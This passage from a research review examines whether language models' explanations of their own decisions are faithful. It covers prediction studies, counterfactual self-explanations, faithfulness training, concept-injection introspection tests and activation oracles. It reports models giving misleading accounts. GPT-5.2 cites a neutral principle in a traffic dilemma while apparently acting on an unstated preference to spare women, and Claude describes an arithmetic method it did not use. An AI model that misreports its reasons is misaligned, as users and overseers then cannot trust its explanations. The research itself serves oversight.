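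| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 | 7.8 |

The smallest models explained themselves worst, but above a modest size, bigger models were not clearly better, and more reasoning before the answer helped little. The Qwen 3 models' explanations, at about 135 words, helped predictors more than their chains of thought, which averaged 722. This somewhat supports asking a model "why?" instead of reading its reasoning, although the predictors may have lost track of the longer texts.

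The gain varied widely between subjects. It was 42.8 per cent for diabetes and 6.0 per cent for the traffic dilemmas, where one Gemma model's explanations made the predictors considerably worse (−30.4 per cent).

Some errors were unavoidable, because a model that sometimes answers the same question differently can't be fully predicted. Mayne and colleagues asked two models the same questions many times and estimated that a predictor who always knew the most likely answer would reach a gain of 77.8 per cent for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. The actual gains were both around 35 per cent, so most of the shortfall has another cause.

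### Explanations borrowed from other models

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whoever wrote it. Without one, the predictors expected the model to change its answer too often. When the model had given the same answer to both cases, one predictor wrongly expected a change 35.4 per cent of the time without the explanation and 18.2 per cent with it. An explanation that merely argued for the first answer could have caused this drop.

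Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. If explanations contain only general knowledge about hearts or incomes, the swap should make no difference.

The models' own explanations produced larger gains than borrowed ones in all five families. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9 per cent with their own explanations and 31.7 per cent with borrowed ones. The Gemma 3 models had the smallest difference, with gains of 35.0 and 33.2 per cent. The advantage held even when the borrowed explanations came from stronger models. The researchers take this as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model has information about itself that an outside observer lacks.

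The advantage is real but small. Borrowed explanations provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, so the predictors mostly learned how a competent system would judge such cases. The rest may come from introspection, but it could also arise if the model explains an answer by working out what would justify it. The model would then draw on its own beliefs about heart disease and apply the same beliefs to the next patient. This could make it better than another system at explaining its answers, even if it detected nothing about the computation behind them.

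### The traffic dilemma and other misleading explanations

In 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations "highly misleading", which is a little strong because the count includes cases the predictors would have got wrong anyway.

Their best example does fit the label, though. GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car go straight on, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It chose to go straight on, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". The researchers then swapped the men and women. The stated principle still required the car to go straight on, but GPT-5.2 made it swerve, which again killed the men.

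A preference for sparing women would account for both choices. The model's explanation didn't mention this preference. It gave a respectable principle instead, which the model stopped following when it would have led to women's deaths. Each model answered each question only once, so a single reversal could be due to chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved in much the same way on the same dilemma.

Outside the traffic dilemmas, the researchers found little sign that models' explanations were least faithful about embarrassing features. In the income questions, misleading explanations became more common when a person's education or occupation was changed, but not when race, sex or age was. In the breast cancer questions, radiation therapy had the largest effect, raising the rate of misleading explanations by 83 per cent. The researchers think the models mostly had difficulty describing how they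 used such features. None of these tasks gave a model an obvious reason to conceal anything, so the results may not apply to situations that do.

### Asking a model what would have changed its answer

The applicant can ask the chatbot directly what would have got her the loan, instead of leaving an observer to work out its next answer. Suppose she earns £28,000 and the model would accept her at £31,000 or more. If the chatbot answered "an income of £90,000", that would be true but of little use to her. If it answered "an income of £29,000", she could earn another £1,000 and still be refused.

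An earlier study by Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), tested whether models can find the figure in between. The researchers made datasets small enough to map completely. In one, a model had to judge from a person's age and education whether he or she earned more than $50,000. With 80 ages and 24 levels of education, there are only 1,920 possible people. The researchers asked each model about all of them, so they knew the smallest change that would flip any answer. Two other datasets, on house prices and heart disease, had four features each.

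When the researchers simply asked for a change that would flip the answer, the seven models nearly always gave one that worked (97.14 per cent of the time for income), but the changes were far bigger than necessary. When OpenAI's o3 had to alter a house so that o3 would value it at over $1.5 million, 46 per cent of its suggestions were the largest house the dataset allowed, which someone could suggest without knowing anything about o3. That house had 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors.

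When the models were asked for the smallest change, their success rate for income fell to 36.30 per cent. They now changed too little, like the chatbot that tells the applicant £29,000 would be enough. Across all the models and datasets, they named an exact smallest change in 14.9 per cent of cases, compared with 2.89 per cent when they weren't asked for a small change.

Poor arithmetic can't explain this, at least for the best models. Given four alternatives, o3 picked the one closest to the original in all 1,000 trials. The answers were also stable enough to predict. When the researchers reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4 per cent of its failed suggestions failed under every wording.

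One model's reasoning suggests a simpler cause. In 30 chains of thought the researchers read, a DeepSeek model compared distances correctly but treated the decision as another system's and did not work out what its own answer would be. Instructions to predict its own answers step by step raised its success rate only from 21.44 to 23.34 per cent. Mayne and colleagues point out that ordinary training never rewards a model for correctly predicting how it would behave in another conversation.

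The conversation in which someone checks the claim can greatly affect the result. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, asked models to rewrite school mathematics problems so that their answer would be a particular number. Llama 3.1 70B had correctly worked out that a box of sweets weighed 16 pounds. Asked to make the answer 25, it changed a 2 in the problem to a 3. The correct answer to the new problem was 22, and the model answered 26 in a new conversation.

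Such failures may show bad arithmetic more than poor self-knowledge, since the models had to answer without writing out any working. Comparing results with and without the earlier exchange in view is more revealing. None of one Mistral model's rewritten problems produced the target number in a fresh conversation, but 86 per cent did when the model could still see the earlier exchange. That exchange contained the target number, and the model tended to repeat it. On yes-or-no decisions such as whether to grant a loan, the larger models' suggested changes worked in 84 to 90 per cent of fresh conversations, and leaving the exchange in view helped one model and hurt the others. An applicant who asks in the same chat whether they would be accepted at £29,000 may get a yes that a new application would not get.

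More recent results are more favourable to large models. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had ten open-weight models edit film reviews and e-SNLI pairs to reverse their own answers. The success rate correlated with model size (0.87) and rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Mayne and colleagues had found no clear relationship with ability in 2025, but they used different tasks. Almost any reader will judge a film review differently if "terrible" becomes "great", so a model can succeed by understanding reviews, without knowing at what point its own answer would change.

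Kalyvas and colleagues also had each model first name the words behind its answer and then edit only those. The edits became smaller and overlapped more with the words people had marked as important, which made the explanations more plausible. They were also less faithful, because the edits reversed the model's own answer less often.

### How a helpful explanation can miss the turning point

Models' explanations help observers predict the models' answers, but the models often can't identify what would change those answers. Both findings can be true because the second task requires much more precise knowledge.

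Suppose a model judges heart disease mainly by age, and its answer for a particular man would change at 54. The explanation "His age puts him at risk" leads an observer to expect the same answer for a man of 70 and a different one for a man of 35, but it doesn't help with a man of 52. The 2026 study mostly tested predictions like those for the men of 70 and 35. It grouped ages into ranges and used whatever similar cases the data contained, and even then the explanations removed only about a third of the errors. The 2025 study required the exact age at which the answer would change, which is 54 in this example.

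People showed a similar split when they chose between homes to rent. They knew how much weight they had given each feature better than they knew how they had combined the features, and the combination determines the turning point.

The 2025 study also used older models, including o3, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their successors, used in the 2026 study, may be better at finding the point at which their own answers would change. But the small advantage over borrowed explanations suggests that the newer models were not drawing on detailed knowledge of themselves. The loan applicant could reasonably treat "your income was the main reason" as a clue, but she shouldn't rely on "£31,000 would have been enough" until someone has tested it by submitting an application with that income.

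### Training models to mention what changed their answers

If ordinary training doesn't reward self-knowledge, developers could add training that does. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) bases such training on the word-insertion test. In its example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and a model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. If the question says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the model might answer that Jordan wanted to take the credit. A faithful explanation of the new answer should then mention the secrecy. If the answer stays the same, the explanation should leave the word out.

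The researchers inserted either neutral words or hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". They measured success by the correlation between two yes-or-no facts: whether the insertion changed the answer, and whether the explanation mentioned it. Suppose an insertion changes 50 answers out of 100. If the model mentions it in 40 of those explanations and in 10 of the other 50, the correlation is

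(40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / √(50 × 50 × 50 × 50) = 0.6

A model that mentions every insertion gets no credit for it, whereas it would pass the 2023 test perfectly.

Cheah and colleagues first trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their decision. For neutral words, the correlation between these replies and the truth rose from −0.013 to 0.537 for Llama and from 0.110 to 0.552 for Qwen. But when the researchers asked the models to explain their answers, the models often gave generic explanations, such as that the word did not affect the decision.

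In a second kind of training, the model wrote 16 explanations for each altered question. Each explanation earned a reward if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer or omitted one that had not. Training made the explanations with above-average rewards more likely. The correlation for neutral words reached 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen, and for hints it reached up to 0.664. The paper prints identical scores on hints for both kinds of training, so one pair may be a mistake. The improvement carried over to question sets that the models had not trained on.

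The effect of training carried over much less to a different kind of insertion. Llama scored 0.178 on hints after training only on neutral words. Qwen showed no such transfer, and neither model showed any transfer from hints to neutral words. A bank that trained its chatbot to admit the influence of one kind of irrelevant detail therefore couldn't assume that it would admit the influence of another kind.

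The researchers also decided which insertions were influential by testing each model before training, and did not update the list as the model changed. Some of the apparent gain could therefore come from the models' decisions shifting to match the old labels. The researchers did not measure this shift or check whether the models still answered as well as before. The explanations also became shorter, since a shorter explanation is less likely to mention the wrong thing.

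Another weakness of the reward is that it treats a factor as influential only if it reverses the answer. An applicant's debts might be the main reason for a refusal without being decisive alone, and a model trained this way would learn to leave them out. The training is better suited to exposing a stray influence than to explaining a decision fully.

### Doubts about testing with altered inputs

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing faithfulness tests don't suit self-explanations. Most of these tests alter the input and look for a change in the answer, but a language model's answer may change for no good reason, or stay the same when it shouldn't. A model may still predict whether a review is favourable after the test removes every word that expresses an opinion, because it can rely on what it learned in training. Altered text can also read so oddly that a model refuses to answer.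 Asking for an explanation can also affect the decision being explained.

These criticisms seriously weaken the word-insertion test, in which random adverbs and adjectives changed more than a third of the answers. They weaken the normalized gain less, because its altered cases are real ones that don't read oddly, and repeated runs showed that random variation accounted for less than half of the shortfall. On three of the datasets, the gain for Qwen 3 32B varied only between 26.3 and 29.9 per cent across different wordings of the request. Herrewijnen and colleagues don't discuss simulatability because they consider it rooted in faithfulness and plausibility, so they don't say which of their objections would apply to it.

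They want researchers to also ask whether an explanation helps someone act well. A medical system, for instance, could list the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. It wouldn't matter much how the model arrived at its list, because the doctor could check each item against the patient's notes.

This is a sensible way to use a fluent but unreliable explainer, but it helps a person decide what to do instead of showing why the model decided as it did. Herrewijnen and colleagues concede that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so explanations of decisions a model has already made still need to be tested for faithfulness.

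## Whether models can report their own internal activity, 2024 to 2026

Tests with altered inputs can't show whether a model's explanation drew on information about its own computation or was a guess that a well-read outsider could have made. To distinguish the two, researchers have begun to compare the model's activations with what it says.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, adds two-digit numbers. A single unit in a network is often involved in several unrelated computations, so the researchers built a replacement network that roughly reproduces the original's activations from 30 million "features". A feature is a pattern of activity that tends to occur with one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 9. For any prompt, the researchers could then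 graph which features contributed to which others and to the answer.

For 36 + 59, the graph had two parallel paths. One path approximated the sum. In it, a feature for adding something near 57 fed into one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which fed into one for sums near 92. The other path dealt only with the last digit. A feature for numbers ending in 9 fed into one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which fed into one for sums ending in 5. Claude answered 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

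The researchers then asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found that the same features had produced it. Claude's account is partly right, because the network did handle the ones digits, 6 and 9, separately. But the tens digit came from a rough estimate of the whole sum, not from adding 3, 5 and a carried 1 as Claude described.

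Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the mismatch comes from training. Claude learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people wrote, but it has to learn to add without such a guide and develops its own method. The networks that explained their bird identifications in 2016 had the same weakness. Claude's explanation is more plausible than theirs because it describes a correct way to do the sum.

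The tracing gave the researchers satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured a small part of the computation, so they could have missed a carrying step. Experiments on Claude itself still support the main finding. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active when Claude predicted the year of volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced it with a feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found the same types of feature in Llama 3.1 8B, using a different method and 10,000 sums.

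### Correct reports that need no inside information

Claude's mistake shows that a model can lack access to a method it has just used, but a correct account would not have shown that it had access. Chatbots have a setting called temperature, which controls how often they choose less likely words. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a model had to report its own temperature. After being asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature, whatever the setting. It would sometimes have been right, but anyone who read the sentence could have made the same guess.

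Singh and colleagues argue that a test of introspection must at least require privileged access, which an outsider lacks. They found that two well-known tests don't require it. In one, researchers computed labels from a model's activations as it read short descriptions of actions, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". The researchers then showed the model some labelled examples and asked it to label new ones. It did much better than chance, which they took as evidence that it could monitor its own activations.

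Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words alone, before the model had processed them. This classifier predicted one kind of label at least as well as the model did. They also made another kind of label arbitrary, so that it still depended on the model's activations but no longer on what the sentences meant. The model's accuracy then fell almost to the level it would have reached by always giving the more common label.

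The other test asked models to report on conflicting beliefs. For example, a model that has learned that Paris is the capital of France reads evidence that the capital is Rome, then has to report how strongly its activations favour Paris. Llama 3 70B chose the correct level out of three 46 per cent of the time, while a classifier given only the words "France" and "Rome" was right 50 per cent of the time. Such reports may still be correct, but there is no reason to ask the model for them if a classifier can do as well without access to the model's activations.

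### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict their own responses to prompts without first producing them. For example, a model had to give the second character of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount". If it would have written "Fuji", the right answer was "u". Other questions asked whether the model's next number in a series would be even, or whether it would choose the option that made more money. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

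At first the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model, or trained it further, on 30,000 facts about its own behaviour. They trained other models on the same facts and tested all the models on new kinds of prompt. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it, by 49.4 per cent to 36.6 per cent. More training examples did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2 per cent.

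A further experiment suggests that the models weren't just repeating facts they had learned about themselves. The researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. Afterwards, GPT-4o's predictions of its own behaviour matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent of the time.

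*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that a model may predict itself best just because models trained on different text differ from one another. If so, Llama's advantage over GPT-4o might show only that GPT-4o is unlike Llama. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities, and it calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

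Even if the advantage is real, it does little to help models explain their decisions. Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, with some layers working out "Fuji" and later layers picking out the second letter. This would explain why the models failed at questions about longer answers, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. A model that simulates itself has access to what it would answer, which the bank could learn more reliably by running the model, but it may have no access to why it would give that answer.

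One of the negative results bears directly on whether models can report the reasons for their answers. The researchers tested whether models could predict when a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would change their answers. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5 per cent of the time, so Llama had no advantage in predicting what would sway it.

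### Reporting trained-in preferences

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked models to report what had influenced their choices, as an earlier study had asked people choosing homes to rent. They first gave GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini preferences that nobody could guess. In one case the model had to imagine being Macbeth and choose between pairs of flats that differed in five ways, including floor area and ceiling height. The researchers drew a weight between −100 and 100 at random for each attribute. Macbeth preferred the flat with the higher value of

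*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*₅*a*₅

where each *w* is a weight and each *a* is the flat's score on that attribute.

Suppose the weights are −60 for floor area and 90 for ceiling height, and the flats are otherwise the same. A large flat that scores 0.9 and 0.5 on these attributes gets −54 + 45 = −9. A small one that scores 0.3 and 0.4 gets −18 + 36 = 18, so Macbeth takes the smaller flat with the lower ceiling, a choice people would not predict from common sense.

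The models trained on 50 choices by each of 100 characters, and the training text never mentioned the weights. The researchers then used a fresh set of choices to estimate the weights each model was actually using. In separate conversations, they asked each model how heavily it was weighing each attribute. The correlation between the reported and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the training, the same models' reports barely correlated with these weights (0.10 and −0.01), so general knowledge can't explain the result. The models also couldn't have inferred the weights by rereading their choices, because those were in other conversations.

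A correlation of 0.54 is moderate, with the reports accounting for about 29 per cent of the variation in the weights. The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, not far below the 0.80 found in people.

This training also helped with characters for whom the models had no trained-in preferences. GPT-4o's correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and GPT-4o-mini's from 0.40 to 0.70. That result is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because a model choosing a breakfast cereal for Jean Valjean, for example, may use the same common sense to make the choice and to describe it.

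Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training on Macbeth's choices may also have taught the models to describe his preferences, much as a person may know that she is impatient without observing her own impatience. Such stored knowledge could help a bank that wants to know a model's general policy. But a model might correctly report that it usually gives most weight to income and still be wrong about why it refused a particular applicant, if the actual reason was that she applied at 1:10 a.m.

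### Noticing a concept that researchers had inserted

Researchers can test whether a model's report depends on what is happening in its network at the time by changing the activations and leaving the text unchanged. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) did this with Claude models. Lindsey recorded a model's activations after a request such as "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activations for other words. The result was a list of numbers that represented dust.

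Lindsey then told the model that researchers could insert thoughts into its network, and asked whether it detected one. While it processed the question and replied, he added the numbers for dust to its activations. Nothing in the conversation mentioned dust. To succeed, the model had to say that it detected a thought and only then name the right concept. If it had written "dust" first, it could have learned about the insertion from its own text.

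At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an insertion. The inserted numbers did not increase its yes answers to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to say yes does not explain the result. Lindsey also considered whether the model might claim to detect a thought so that it could talk about the inserted concept, such as dust. He told it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and it still succeeded in 18 per cent of 50 trials.

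Lindsey set four conditions for what he calls introspective awareness:

- Accuracy: the model describes its internal state correctly.
- Grounding: the description depends on that state, so a different state would have produced a different description.
- Internality: this influence does not pass through text the model has already written.
- Metacognitive representation: the network represents the state as its own, for example as "a thought about love", and does not just have an urge to write "love".

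Lindsey acknowledges that he did not directly demonstrate the last of these. Detection was also unreliable. After he inserted the concept of the ocean, the model wrote that it detected nothing and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When he asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had detected the concept. Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, did best, so later models may do better. Among the other models, however, capability did not strongly predict success.

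Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to asking a model for an explanation. He put the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense, then asked about it. The model called the word an accident. But when he also inserted a representation of "bread" into the model's activations from before that word, the model said it had meant to write it. Its account of the reply therefore depended partly on its activations, and not only on the visible text. The claim that it meant to write the word was still false, since Lindsey had put it there in both cases. A model can have access to its internal states and still give a false explanation if it misjudges what those states caused.

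### Mistaking an odd request for an inserted thought

Singh and colleagues accept that Lindsey's test requires privileged access, because the text is the same with and without the insertion, but they doubt that the models specifically detected an insertion. In Lindsey's trials, "my activations were altered" and "something is unusual" were always true together, so a model that could detect only that something was unusual would have done just as well.

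The researchers added trials in which they left the activations alone but gave the model a strange prompt, which said that the model was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. Only Anthropic can alter Claude's activations, so they used models whose weights anyone can download. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B behaved much like Claude on Lindsey's original task, detecting a fair number of inserted thoughts with few false alarms. But both also reported inserted thoughts when they had received only the strange prompt. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third possible answer, Llama's accuracy was close to chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

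Lindsey had anticipated part of this objection, writing that the model might recognise only some property of an inserted thought, such as being out of place. His trials also required the model to name the concept, which takes more than a general sense that something is odd. Singh and colleagues cite Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who found that models could detect an insertion without being able to identify it. That finding does not explain Claude's successes at naming concepts, but researchers would have to give Claude the strange prompts to learn whether it also confuses them with insertions.

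Singh and colleagues asked for evidence from inside the networks, and some has since appeared. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies internal components, called a gate and a router, that influence whether a model reports an alteration and where it says the alteration occurred. This is good evidence of grounding, but it doesn't settle the dispute over Lindsey's last condition, because a component can pass on a signal without representing it as a fact about the network.

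### How easy the reported information is to find

Reporting an inserted signal may also depend on a much simpler ability than the word "introspection" suggests. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave a model nine short sentences, altered its activations during one of them, and asked it which one. They used OLMo 3 32B because its developers have published versions from every stage of training. For comparison, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input, to identify the same sentence.

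The inserted signal was strong, about four times the size of a typical activation. Early in training, after 8.4 billion words or parts of words, the probe identified the altered sentence 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model was right 11.1 per cent of the time, the rate expected from guessing among nine sentences. By the end of general training, the probe reached 99.1 per cent and the model 89.6 per cent. So for a long time the model contained the information in an easily readable form but could not report it.

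The probe was right 37.2 per cent of the time even on an untrained model with random weights. An alteration leaves a trace simply because of how the network passes numbers along. Rubin and colleagues conclude that a model may report such traces without being able to inspect its computation more widely. They don't rule out introspection, and they note that the model may not use the same information as the probe. The fully trained model's score fell from 89.6 to 37.7 per cent when the researchers inserted the signal at layer 6 of the network instead of layer 0.

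The reasons for a loan decision are unlikely to leave such an obvious trace. Nobody adds a large signal to the activations to represent an application made at night, and the effect of the hour mixes with the effects of income and debts.

### What a useful explanation needs

Singh and colleagues use a demanding definition of "introspection", which requires a system to represent its own states and not merely respond to them. They describe a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever certain numbers in a network exceed a threshold. The rule could be right every time, but it would not be introspecting, because it only responds to the numbers. They say that not all of the researchers they criticise claimed introspection in this sense.

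An applicant who wants to know why a bank refused her doesn't need the bank's chatbot to represent its own reasoning. She would have a faithful explanation if the chatbot said "you applied at 1:10 a.m." when, and only when, the hour had caused the refusal. The explanation would have to meet Lindsey's first two conditions, accuracy and grounding, but not his third, since a model that correctly worked out its reason by rereading its own text would serve her as well. An outside program, such as TalkToModel, could also supply the explanation.

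The failures described above matter even by this looser standard. A model that can detect only that something is unusual can't tell the applicant whether the hour or her debts counted against her. If its report uses only what an outsider could infer, it will fail when the real reason is one nobody would guess, which is when she most needs the report.

### Training models to describe their own computations

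In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to give specific reports that researchers could check. They proposed the privileged access hypothesis, that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than a different model trained to explain them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the core hypotheses of research on networks' internal mechanisms.

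For one task, the researchers inserted a feature of Llama 3.1 8B among a model's input words and asked the model what sort of text activates the feature. If the feature responds to Tokyo, New York and Paris, a good description is "city names". The correct descriptions came from a public collection of labelled features. The researchers trained several models on part of the collection and tested them on the rest. They also tested the models on whole sets of activations, which are harder to describe because they mix many features.

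The table's middle column gives a score out of 100 for how closely the descriptions matched the correct ones. The last column shows how well descriptions of whole activations predicted where similar activity would occur in other text, as a correlation multiplied by 100.

| Model that described Llama 3.1 8B | Features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
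| Llama 3.1 8B with chatbot training | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without this training, best of five tries | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Llama 3.1 8B described itself better than either Qwen3 8B or the much larger Llama 3.1 70B described it. But its older relative, Llama 3 8B, described it equally well, which doesn't fit the hypothesis as stated. Li and colleagues suggest that the result depends on how similar the two models' activations are. A result from the 70B model supports this. Its activations are longer lists of numbers, so it needed a conversion step. When that step started from random values instead of ones already fitted to match the two models, the 70B model's score on whole activations fell from 33.8 to 12.6. A model may therefore be good at describing itself because it can interpret activations like its own, which closely related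 models can also do.

Another task used pairs of unfinished sentences such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of". The researchers copied some of Qwen3 8B's activations from the Rome sentence into the Paris one, then recorded whether its answer changed and, if so, to what. A copy of Qwen trained on these results described the outcome completely correctly 64.0 per cent of the time, compared with 54.1 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B trained on the same results and 5.0 per cent for Qwen without this training.

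The remaining task used hints, which earlier studies had found reasoning models often fail to mention. Qwen answered multiple-choice questions ending with a line such as "Hint: A", and the explaining model had to state whether Qwen's answer would change without the hint, and to what. The trained copy of Qwen was completely correct 83.4 per cent of the time, the trained Llama 58.1 per cent and an untrained Qwen 8.9 per cent. The untrained Qwen predicted a change only 8.6 per cent of the time, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that the hint changed Qwen's answer in about half of them.

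This is the most encouraging result for someone who wants an explanation, because it concerns the actual cause of a particular answer and the copy's lead over the outsider is large. Before training, Qwen's reports about the hint were nearly useless. The copy may succeed by simulating Qwen's answer with and without the hint, as Binder's models seem to have done, which would be a good way to find out whether the hint mattered. But someone has to tell the copy which part of the input to consider, and the applicant doesn't know to ask about the hour.

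The trained copy also explains the original Qwen rather than itself, because training changes the copy's behaviour. A bank could handle this by using the original to make decisions and the copy to explain them. Li and colleagues say that in high-stakes cases people must still check such descriptions against direct experiments on the model.

### Models that answer questions about activations

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, called activation oracles, to take in some of another model's activations and answer questions about them in ordinary language. The oracles' training included conversations about activations, yes-or-no classification tasks, and predicting the text that came before or after a set of activations. Karvonen and colleagues found that more varied training made the oracles better at tasks unlike those they had practised.

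In one demonstration, researchers trained a model to play a game in which it gives a user hints about a secret word, "tree", but must never say it. The oracle could name both the word and the aim of the game from the model's activations. Such a tool is useful when a model won't or can't describe itself. Unlike a list of features, an oracle can also answer follow-up questions.

The oracle is still a language model trained to produce likely answers, so it may make the same kinds of mistakes as other language models. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a problem it calls text inversion. Activations contain much information about the text that produced them, so an oracle can reconstruct that text and base its answers on it. Those answers could match the answers of an oracle that truly read the model's internal state, making the two hard to tell apart in tests. The paper also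 tries to improve the oracles with better training conversations, text written by the model under study, and activations from several layers and places in the text. It expects larger gains from a better way of training oracles to predict nearby text, but nobody has found one yet.

Text inversion would be especially hard to catch when the obvious answer is false. Suppose someone gave an oracle Claude's activations for 36 + 59 and asked how Claude added the numbers. The oracle might reconstruct the problem from the activations and reply, falsely, that Claude carried the 1.
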